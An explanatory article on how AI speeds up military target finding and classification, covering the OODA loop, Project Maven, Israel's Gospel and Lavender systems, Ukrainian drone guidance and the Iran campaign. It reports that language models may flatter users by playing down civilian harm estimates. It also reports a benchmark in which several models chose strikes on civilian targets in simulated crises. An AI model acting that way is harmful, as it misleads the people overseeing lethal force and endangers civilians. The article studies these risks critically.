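# Human command over lethal force when AI speeds up finding and identifying targets

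## What are the observe and orient phases, and where does the commander decide?

Military targeting is the process in which armed forces choose people and objects to attack, decide whether and how to attack them, and judge the result afterwards. The commander, who is the person with authority to order or approve an attack, whatever their rank, rarely gathers the information in person. Analysts collect and interpret it, then pass up nominations, which are proposals to consider a particular person or object for attack. Reviewers check each nomination before it reaches the commander and may send it back or drop it. In several armed forces, artificial intelligence now does part of this work by sorting images, intercepted signals and location records, labelling what they show and producing nominations of its own, but the commander still approves or refuses the attack.

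Writers on the subject often break the process down with the OODA loop, a model of decision-making as observing, orienting, deciding and acting. It comes from John Boyd, a United States Air Force colonel who set out his ideas in long briefings. Observing means collecting information about a situation from sensors, reports and databases. Orienting means interpreting that information to judge what an object is, what it is doing and why it matters. For example, air-defence operators observe a moving point on radar, with its height and speed. They orient when they judge whether it is an airliner off course or a bomber, and nearly everything the commander does next depends on that judgement.

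### The loop that Boyd drew

*Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) traces Boyd's only drawing of the loop to a short briefing in 1995, two years before his death. The drawing is much more complicated than the circle of four boxes that most people first see, with its lesson that the side that goes around faster wins. The 2018 printing of Boyd's slides accidentally cut off part of the drawing, but Air University's *Errata* shows all of it.

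In that picture, information passes from observation to orientation, decision and action, much as in the circle. But the results of decisions and actions also return to observation as feedback, along with outside information and changed circumstances. Two more arrows, both labelled "implicit guidance and control", start from orientation. One runs back to observation, because what people already believe is happening affects where they look and what they notice. The other bypasses decision and runs straight to action, because a practised pilot or gun crew often acts on a reading of the situation without making a separate decision. Boyd also wrote "hypothesis" beside decision and "test" beside action. On this view, a decision is a guess about the world, and acting on it shows whether the guess was right. In targeting, that test may be a strike on the wrong house, and the feedback that reveals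 the mistake comes too late to help the people inside.

Boyd (2018), in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a posthumous edition of slides from 1987, called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop" because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. He described it as a person's store of genetic heritage, cultural tradition and previous experience. His 1995 diagram of the loop adds new information and the process of taking ideas apart and recombining them. Two officers can watch the same video of men loading a truck and reach opposite decisions if one has spent a year watching rocket crews and the other grew up on a farm.

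The circle came partly from Boyd himself, though. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on a blog about Boyd's ideas, he was still describing the loop as a straight sequence in 1989. He had already described orientation as influencing the other parts in his 1987 slides, so he seems to have had the idea for some years before he found a way to draw it. Chet Richards's 2020 article *Boyd's OODA Loop* argues that organisations that treat the loop as a simple circle lose much of its value.

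Boyd also advocated speed. Brown and Osinga show that in the mid-1970s he was advising fighter pilots to work at a faster tempo than their adversaries. They read his larger aim as adaptability, meaning that one's own side keeps adjusting to events while the enemy loses the capacity to do so. A force that cycles quickly on a false orientation makes its mistakes sooner. Still, the reading that emphasizes speed prevailed in policy. In 1996 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff promised "OODA-loop dominance" over future opponents, and Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, finds that the loop underlies joint all-domain command and control, the Pentagon's design for connecting sensors and forces across the services.

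Critics have also attacked the model itself. Brown and Osinga, who defend Boyd, record the complaint that he never tested it as a hypothesis. They also cite the British officer J. P. Storr, who objected that real headquarters contain no such loops, only many decision processes running at once at several levels. Storr's objection is fair, and it applies to a targeting staff. The loop is useful for identifying which task a machine has taken over, but it does not show how well a headquarters works.

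### From finding an object to assessing the strike

Military doctrines differ in how they model the targeting process. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several of these models into four phases: setting the goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the effect. The table below divides these phases into smaller steps and lists them alongside Boyd's terms. The last column shows who usually carries out each step, though this varies between armed forces and kinds of operation.

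| Step | Part of the loop | Who normally acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set the goals and limits of the campaign | Background to orientation | Political leaders and senior commanders |
| Find and track an object | Observe | Sensor operators and intelligence analysts |
| Say what it is and nominate it | Orient | Intelligence analysts and targeting staff |
| Check the nomination, estimate harm to civilians, propose a weapon | Orient | Reviewers, legal advisers and weapons specialists |
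| Approve or refuse the attack | Decide | The commander |
| Carry out the attack | Act | Aircrew, drone operators or gun crews |
| Assess the result | Observe again, as feedback | Intelligence analysts, who report to the commander |

A planned strike on a bridge can take days or weeks to go through these steps. When the target is a vehicle that will be gone in ten minutes, a few people in one room may do most of them, some at the same time. Blanchard and Bruun stress that the phases overlap and run in both directions. They add that a decision to use force takes effect during the mission but can originate much earlier.

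On paper, then, the commander decides at one step out of seven, and the earlier steps have already narrowed that decision. An analyst can spare a building by not nominating it as a target, and the commander may never hear of it. If the analyst instead describes it as a weapons store, a strike becomes much more likely. Commanders depended on their staffs in this way long before targeting software existed.

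AI is used mainly in these earlier steps. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, describes how AI changes each phase. Orientation once depended on an individual's training and experience. Software now helps merge data from many sources and find patterns. Raska expects that machine-learning models will continuously update their account of the situation and that some decisions will go ahead with limited human oversight.

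That last part is a forecast, but the description of the present matches what Blanchard and Bruun found in published reports. According to those reports, armed forces already use such software to nominate and rank targets, for example by comparing a person's habits with those of people under suspicion. During missions, one Israeli system reportedly uses phone locations to alert its operators when a targeted person reaches a given place. Blanchard and Bruun doubt that AI yet does much to help set overall goals.

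When software ranks candidate targets, the order determines which ones people examine first and which they may never reach. The ranking therefore guides observation, an influence Boyd represented with an arrow from orientation back to observation. If a commander asks to see the evidence on the top ten nominations, the software has already determined which candidates the commander will review.

### Software that advises and weapons that select

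An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers classifications, target proposals or courses of action to a human who decides. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI, and Blanchard and Bruun note that some people count landmines as autonomous weapon systems. Such a weapon uses target profiles that people programmed in advance. It operates only in the execution phase, whereas decision-support software can be used in almost any phase of the cycle.

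Autonomous weapons and decision-support software differ most in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software harms nobody until a person accepts the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore conclude that efforts to reduce the risk from decision-support software must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output.

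A weapon with a human "in the loop" fires only after a human approves, while a weapon with a human "on the loop" fires unless the human watching it intervenes. The loop here is the machine's own sequence of sensing and firing, not Boyd's. Both phrases describe only where a human can approve or veto an attack, not who interpreted the information that led to it.

The same equipment can be used in either of the two arrangements. In the US Patriot air-defence missile system's manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, but the operator must engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently. Blanchard and Bruun use the Patriot to argue that the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons must depend on how a system is used, including its configuration and the rules of engagement, and not on the hardware alone.

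Manual mode also shows how little an operator may decide when making the final decision. A track might appear on a crew's radar screen, and the software compares its speed, height and course with stored profiles and labels it an incoming missile. The operator sees only a symbol and a few numbers, has perhaps a minute to act, and fires. A human made the final decision and could have chosen not to fire. But the software had already settled whether the object was a missile, so the operator was deciding only whether to shoot down an incoming missile, which has an obvious answer. If the track had been a friendly aircraft with a faulty identification signal, the operator could have saved it only by doubting the label, and would have needed other information to do so. In auto-fire mode, the same error would have led to an attack without anyone's agreement. Manual mode adds a chance to stop the attack,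 but the value of that chance depends on what else the operator knows.

### Authority, control and responsibility

People who describe that operator as a human in control tend to confuse authority to order an attack with control over what happens and responsibility afterwards. Authority comes from rank, delegation and rules, and it determines whose order counts. Control is a question of fact, and depends on whether the person understands enough, and can do enough, for their choice to change the outcome. Responsibility concerns who must answer for the outcome, whether in a court, at a disciplinary hearing or before a parliament.

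Authority, control and accountability do not always rest with the same person. A commander who approves forty nominations in an hour has full authority over each one but may have very little control over any of them. An engineer who sets the score above which software nominates a person has some control over who dies but no authority to order a strike. Blanchard and Bruun observe that both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems can require choices about targeting, such as general types of target, during design and development, well before deployment. The commander may then have to answer for a strike that they had no real means of judging.

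Boyd was unhappy with the phrase "command and control" and went back to the definitions. He took command to be the ability to direct, order or compel, and control to be the power to regulate, restrain or verify, usually against some standard. He traced "control" to the medieval Latin for a "counter roll", or checklist. A counter roll was a duplicate register, and a clerk could catch a false entry in one copy by comparing it with the other. This old sense of control, which requires a second source, is worth keeping.

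Boyd copied an example from the historian Martin van Creveld onto his slides. In the June 1967 war, the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish received reports through the usual channels, but he also flew from unit to unit, listened in on his subordinates' radio networks, and had members of his staff follow two of his divisions in half-tracks and report to him. By his own account, listening in once allowed him to correct an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at a subordinate headquarters. This is one general's recollection, and it flatters him, but it shows that a commander needs an independent source of information to overrule a picture of the battle. A commander working with AI may well have one if the original video is easy to open and there is time to watch it. But if the classification, the supporting evidence and the estimate of civilians nearby all come from the same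 system, the commander has no independent record to check them against.

The commander also needs that picture to apply the law. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, including enemy fighters, and never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and limit the harm. Meaningful human control is a separate standard from policy debate. It has several competing definitions, but it requires a human to have real and not merely formal control over the use of force.

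A commander can apply none of these without a view of what the target is and who is near it. When decision-support software supplies that view, the commander keeps formal authority, because the strike still requires the commander's approval. But the commander may not have enough information or time to reach a different decision.

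## How does AI speed up finding and classifying targets?

Targeting software saves time mostly by automating work that analysts used to do by hand, such as collecting data, searching it for objects of interest and copying the results between systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, recalled in March 2026 that staff once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

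Project Maven began in 2017 by running computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, on drone footage. Its main product today is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. The system shows detections, maps, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces on one screen. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS estimates that about 80,000 people now use the system. US officials say that they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within four days, and that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

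### From an image to a label

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a lorry carrying a water-well drilling rig, parked beside a walled compound. With its mast folded down, the rig looks rather like a missile on a launcher from above.

The software first searches each frame for patches that resemble its training examples and draws a box around the lorry. In Maven, the box is yellow. The later steps deal mostly with what is inside the box, which excludes the people queuing nearby with water containers. A human observer would learn a lot about the lorry from seeing them. Detection can also miss objects, such as a vehicle under trees, and analysts who spend their time on boxed objects are then less likely to find them.

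In the next step, classification, a model compares the patch with a set of categories and outputs a label and a confidence score, perhaps "missile launcher, 0.87". In many classifiers, the scores of all the categories add up to one, so if the engineers included no category for drilling rigs, the model has to score a drilling rig as a launcher, a crane or another listed category. The reviewer may see only the top label, and not that "crane" came second.

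The model learns its categories from images that people label by hand. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reports that thousands of people labelled images for Maven. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project, says a single algorithm needs about 10,000 accurately labelled images. If labellers marked drilling rigs as launchers, the model learns to do the same, often with high confidence. Testing will not reveal the mistake if the same people labelled the test images. Even correctly labelled images cover only the conditions in which they were taken. According to the review, Maven's algorithms struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

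A confidence score is useful when it matches real accuracy, so that about 90 of every 100 objects scored 0.9 are labelled correctly. Engineers can check this on test images, but the scores may stop matching accuracy when conditions change. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that in 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental program that recognised missiles well until the sensor's angle changed. Its accuracy then fell to about 25%, while its confidence was 90%. This was one early program, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. But the same model usually produces both the label and the score, so an unfamiliar view can make both wrong.

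Published figures for Maven's accuracy differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives about 80% for people, vehicles and building types a week after combat trials began. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven was roughly 60% accurate and human analysts 84%. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran Maven's computer vision, claimed in the same year that its models met or exceeded human performance. These figures may cover different models and objects, and the models have probably improved since.

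*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a separate study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, gives some support for the weakness in bad weather. Soldiers there described an algorithm that got worse as the weather shifted. They noticed the change themselves and worked with the developers to improve the algorithm.

### From a label to a nomination

Software then combines the label with other sources, a step engineers call fusion. Suppose a militia member's phone has been near the compound and a database lists the compound as a militia depot. A launcher is more plausible at a depot than at a farm, so the label seems more likely to be correct. But the phone's position may be off by several hundred metres, or the militia member may have sold the phone. The database entry may be six years old, and the depot may now be a clinic. An old entry looks the same as a new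 one unless the screen shows its date.

Fusion can also hide where each piece of evidence came from. Two independent sources that are each wrong one time in ten will both be wrong only about one time in a hundred. But if an analyst listed the compound as a depot because of that same phone, the listing adds no independent evidence, and the error rate is still one in ten. An enemy can exploit this step too. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* lists false sensor data and corrupted training data among the ways to make such software misidentify a target.

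Fusion matters even more when the target is a person, because an image rarely shows whether someone belongs to an armed group. The US National Security Agency's Skynet programme reportedly scored people in Pakistan on their phone records, including their travel and contacts, to find couriers for militant groups. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that such scores were probably only one part of identifying targets. A courier's phone may move much like a travelling salesman's, and the score alone does not show which habits produced it.

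The lorry becomes a nomination when its score passes a threshold or when an analyst selects it. In Maven, human analysts validate the labels, a process that CSIS calls "quick and straightforward". A lower threshold misses fewer launchers but also nominates more drilling rigs. After this step, objects that scored 0.81 and 0.99 can look alike, since both are simply on the list.

Software can then rank the list, for example by threat, urgency and confidence. Missile launchers are dangerous and soon drive away, so the lorry, a drilling rig falsely labelled as a launcher, goes near the top, and reviewers are under pressure to deal with it quickly. The ranking can also reflect a badly chosen goal. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of software that learns to put low-value targets first because they are easy to confirm.

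### Choosing a weapon and showing the result

Maven can also propose and rank the forces that could carry out a strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those transfers were slow, but they may have given more people a chance to question a detection.

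Software that pairs targets with weapons takes each target's label and location as given, so it does not check whether a lorry labelled as a launcher is one. Its estimate of civilian harm may use the same database that the label came from. If that database still lists a compound as a depot when it now holds patients, the estimate may leave them out. The outdated entry then makes the target look more military and the strike look less harmful.

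The proposed plans may not work either. In a US Air Force experiment, software generated attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives 10 seconds for the software and 16 minutes for a human, or about 96 times faster. The larger figure may also count the greater number of plans the software produced. The general who described the experiment said that not all of the plans were viable and that humans would have to check them for the foreseeable future. Maven also covers less than its single screen suggests. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, its designers built it for intelligence and targeting, not for planning missions or keeping aircraft out of each other's way.

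When a reviewer opens the nomination, the lorry appears as a yellow box with a label, perhaps with a score and a list of available aircraft. Blue boxes mark places that forces must not strike, such as civilian infrastructure. A missing blue box can mean either that someone checked the compound and found nothing protected, or that nobody entered the clinic in the database. A reviewer with time to watch the full video could still notice the people with water containers and reject the nomination.

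### What language models add

In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's large language model, to classified networks. Claude later powered Maven's language functions, which let analysts query the data in ordinary language, search documents and draft possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told Manson that language models can also process thousands of detections from computer vision and find patterns over time.

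An anonymous official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the claim without supporting measurements. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That is about 14 seconds per strike. One person cannot examine the evidence on a target in that time, so either other people verify the targets separately or hardly anyone does.

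Language models also introduce errors. A summary can leave out an analyst's doubts, turning "possibly a launcher, poor angle" into "a launcher at a known militia depot." The summary reads just as well if the original detection was wrong. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that models may give users the answers they want, for example by playing down estimates of civilian harm.

Palantir can also change the model while users see much the same screen. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the company's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Palantir's Shyam Sankar, speaking as a contractor, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI, with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Clubic names xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as the new suppliers. Different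 models can make different mistakes at the same task, so any error rates the Pentagon measured with Anthropic's Claude would not carry over to its successors.

### The 20 people and the 2,000

The best-known evidence of Maven's speed is a comparison of staff numbers by Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise. She reported that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and a targeting cell of about 20 people, had matched the performance of the US cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

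Probasco was therefore comparing how many people each cell needed for performance she judged to be equal. She withheld the details of a system still in operation and published no error rate for either cell. The 2003 cell worked in a war, while the corps was training in its Scarlet Dragon exercises, which start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. The organisers of an exercise can know what every target is, which nobody could in Iraq. The figure of 20 covers only the targeting cell and leaves out the people at the 21 or more companies that had helped to develop the software.

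Later publications repeat the comparison with small changes. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates the result to 2022 and names the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory as a partner in the analysis, while CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024. They all rely on the same analysis, so they do not confirm one another. A large saving in staff is plausible because so much of the old work was searching and copying. It is still unknown whether 20 people with Maven identify targets as accurately as 2,000 did without it.

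Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, each one to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### How errors and review time interact

In this invented example, a classifier examines 10,000 objects, of which 200 are lawful targets. It correctly flags 180 of the lawful targets (90%) and misses the other 20. It also wrongly flags 98 of the remaining 9,800 objects (1%). In total it flags 278 objects, of which about 65% are lawful targets.

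This classifier labels 98.8% of the 10,000 objects correctly, but more than a third of its nominations are wrong. Other objects greatly outnumber lawful targets, so even a small error rate among them produces many false nominations. If only 20 of the 10,000 objects were lawful targets, the same classifier would produce 18 true nominations and about 100 false ones, so only about 15% would be correct. A commander therefore cannot judge how far to trust a nomination from the classifier's overall accuracy.

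The time available to check each one follows from a simple formula:

time per nomination = reviewers × minutes on duty ÷ nominations

Four reviewers on duty for 12 hours have 2,880 minutes between them, or about 10 minutes for each of 278 nominations but under 3 minutes for each of 1,000. The real time would be shorter, because the formula leaves out meals, handovers and discussion. The table below assumes that the longer list contains the same share of false nominations as the shorter one.

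| | 278 nominations | 1,000 nominations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for each nomination | About 10 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| False nominations | 98 | About 353 |
| False nominations that pass if reviewers catch 80% | About 20 | About 71 |
| False nominations that pass if reviewers catch 20% | About 78 | About 282 |

The formula does not predict how many errors reviewers will catch, which depends on more than time. If the longer list also lowers their catch rate from 80% to 20%, the number of false nominations that reach the commander rises about fourteenfold, from 20 to 282, even though the total number of nominations rises less than fourfold.

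### A test of language models in simulated conflict

The drilling rig got onto the list because of a false label, but *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested what language models choose when every target is labelled correctly. The October 2025 benchmark put GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 through 90 simulated crises, 30 for each model. In each crisis, six unnamed countries, all controlled by the same model, confronted one another over 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, including diplomacy and cyber operations. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military, civilian and dual-use targets. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both soldiers and civilians.

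LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets in about 67% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about 17%. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per run, compared with 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini-2.5, although only the gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant. Strikes on dual-use targets were much more common, at about 15 to 17 per run for all three models.

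Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike a casualty value based on the death tolls of past attacks. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models tended to choose more harmful strikes as the crisis went on.

The percentages are the share of runs with at least one civilian strike. In each run, six countries can take three actions per turn over 14 turns, or 252 actions in total, and LLaMA-3.1's civilian strikes make up about 1.4% of that total. The share is small, but a misread image cannot explain these choices, because the list plainly described the targets, for example as a hospital or a refugee camp.

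A simulation like this can show that a behaviour occurs and compare models on the same scenario, but it cannot show how often a fielded system would propose an unlawful strike. Drinkall acknowledges that offering 30 actions, 15 of them strikes, may have encouraged aggression. No human players took the same test, so it is unclear whether officers would have done better. The models also played whole governments, with no reviewer or lawyer to reject their choices. All three developers have since released newer models. Military developers might train the behaviour away, or the confusion of real war might make it worse. Drinkall thinks the risks could plausibly persist in models retrained for military use, because harmful associations are hard to remove, but the benchmark did not test any such model.

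## What happened when militaries used these systems in war?

Armed forces have used targeting software in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, but much of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous sources. Official documents and statements are better evidence of what a military claims than of what it did. Others can at least check whether a named witness was in a position to know. Anonymous sources may know far more, but readers have to trust the reporter who spoke to them. Some well-known claims about these wars are inferences by people with no direct knowledge.

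### Gaza: the Gospel and buildings

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has said publicly that it uses a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to produce targets. The Gospel marks buildings and other structures that the army says militants operate from. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 by the left-leaning Israeli outlet +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call, quotes an IDF statement about "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence told the magazine that the system recommended, among other things, the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, the two main armed groups in Gaza.

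Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that the AI-based targets unit the army set up in 2019 had a machine that generated 100 new targets a day in the war of May 2021. Before that, he said, the army had at times created 50 a year in Gaza. Kochavi is a named source, but the lower figure cannot cover every kind of target, because Israel struck more than 5,000 in 2014 alone. The magazine's totals for successive wars give a better idea of the change in pace.

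| War in Gaza | Days | Targets attacked | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | About 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, up to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

These totals cover every target attacked, whoever found it, so they do not show how many the Gospel proposed. But the intelligence sources gave a reason to think the software mattered. They said the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks of bombing in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In 2023 it had not run out after nearly two months.

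Policy also affected the numbers. By the IDF's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes residential towers, banks and universities. The magazine's sources said such attacks mainly aimed to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said all of the attacks had a legitimate military target. Israel first publicly defined this category in 2014, five years before it set up the AI-based unit.

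A former intelligence officer said that a human looks over each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Another source, who had worked in the targets unit, felt that the army judged its staff by how many targets they generated.

Connecting the Gospel to a particular death is much harder. Amnesty International investigated an attack on 10 October 2023 that killed 40 people in an apartment building in Gaza City, and found that a Hamas member lived there but was out at the time. Calling this a Gospel error would be an inference, because an analyst may have proposed the building, and the fault may lie with whoever ordered the strike without checking that the man was at home.

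### Gaza: Lavender and people

Lavender marked people. The main account of it is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on anonymous interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about their own work with AI-generated targets. By their account, the software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned from data on known members, then looked for people who resembled them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, does not name Lavender but lists features that such software could use. These include changing phones every few months and moving house often, both of which civilians who have fled their homes may well do.

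Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. That was the list's peak size, not the number of people attacked or killed. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said the total kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold. On days without enough targets, he said, staff attacked people with lower ratings. When the army defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, the list filled with police officers and civil defence workers.

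The reported 10% error rate comes from a manual check early in the war. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged that 90% had some affiliation with Hamas. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have had no affiliation. The true number could be higher, since a lower threshold lets in weaker cases. It also depends on what counts as affiliation. One officer asked whether it should include people who had left Hamas or who helped it without pay.

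The 10% also does not seem to include the most common mistake B. described, which could happen even when Lavender was right about the man it marked. The man would give his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the air force would then bomb the new owner at home.

The widely quoted figure of 20 seconds also comes from B., who spent that time confirming that the target was male, for example by listening to a voice, because the army assumed that the armed groups had no women. Other officers agreed that this was the only required check on a junior militant's identity. The 20 seconds did not cover the whole approval, because the strike still needed an assessment of harm to civilians. But two officers said that this assessment also followed a preset limit, which in the first weeks allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

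Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person came home, often to a house full of relatives. One source said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered this a serious decision, and said nobody at a high level had made it. According to UN figures, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half of the total, belonged to 1,340 families. These figures support the claim that many people died at home with their relatives, but they do not show whose names came from Lavender.

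The officers' dates do not quite match. They said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. But one officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, and another said the expansion to everyone on the list came some weeks later, as ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, Lavender was still only an aid to analysts during much of that bombing and accounts for fewer of the deaths than the magazine suggests.

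The IDF rejected the main claims in a written reply to *The Guardian*, which had also reported on Lavender.

| Subject | What the officers told +972 Magazine | What the IDF replied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Lavender is | Software that rates how likely a person is to be a militant | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed targets |
| Check on identity | Confirm that a junior target is male | Analysts must verify independently that each target is lawful |
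| Harm to civilians | A preset limit covers all junior militants | Staff assess each target individually |
| Weapons | Unguided bombs for junior militants | Precision-guided munitions in the clear majority of cases |

Much of this reply describes what IDF directives require, whereas the officers described what people did, so both could be telling the truth on several points. The statements about weapons are also compatible, since an air force can use guided bombs for most strikes and unguided ones for junior militants. However, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. The speaker, "Col. Yoav", described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said the army first used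 it in May 2021. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold for attack, and that people made the final decisions. The magazine obtained footage of the lecture, which makes it stronger evidence than an anonymous interview, but it does not show how carefully staff checked names after October 2023.

That part of the account rests on the six officers. Fortune (2024) repeated their claims but said it could not verify them. UPI (2024) reported that an IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The officers' account is credible, in part because some of them defended what they had done. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than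 a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the mechanism "made it easier". But testimony from six people is not enough to establish how common the practice was across the army.

The individual assessments that the IDF describes also depend on knowing who is nearby. Human Rights Watch (2024) warned about Israeli tools that estimate the number of civilians in an area from phone signals at cell towers. Power cuts and damaged networks disconnected many phones in Gaza. Judging from how such tools work, a commander could plausibly conclude that an area was empty when it was not.

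### Ukraine: shared maps and drones that finish the attack

Ukraine uses software to share information about targets and to steer drones. Delta, the Ukrainian defence ministry's battlefield system, gathers reports from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers on a shared digital map. It shows where Russian vehicles and positions are, and people decide which of them to attack. Much of its benefit doesn't depend on AI, because a drone team can pass a location to an artillery battery without going through several headquarters. Software that recognises vehicles in drone footage can speed up the search, but it may have trouble with snow, as Maven's algorithms did in Ukraine.

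Last-stretch guidance helps a drone reach its target despite jamming, which often cuts the radio link as the drone gets close. The pilot typically selects a vehicle on the video and locks the software onto it. The software then keeps the vehicle in the centre of the image and steers towards it until impact, even if the pilot can no longer see or control the drone. The drone is not an autonomous weapon system, because a human selected the target.

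The pilot, or an officer watching the same video, usually approves the attack, and they can review it only while the drone has battery power and a signal. Once the link fails, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. The tracking software may also switch from following an army lorry to following a civilian van that passes in front of it. Most public evidence about how well these drones perform comes from Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. These sources are named, but they have little reason to publicise how often the software follows the wrong vehicle.

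Live video and a human pilot do not guarantee protection for civilians. In 2025, United Nations investigators concluded that Russian drone crews had deliberately attacked civilians in and around Kherson. The crews could see whom they were attacking, so better identification would not have saved the victims.

### Iran: what the figure of 1,000 counts

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US operations in the region as head of US Central Command, acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that humans approved strikes, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

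Accounts of the first 24 hours cite about 1,000 targets, but some describe them as identified by software and others as attacked by US forces. The evidence better supports the second description. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 1,000 Iranian targets "were hit" in that period. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* also counts targets struck, but it takes the number from Bloomberg, so it is not separate confirmation.

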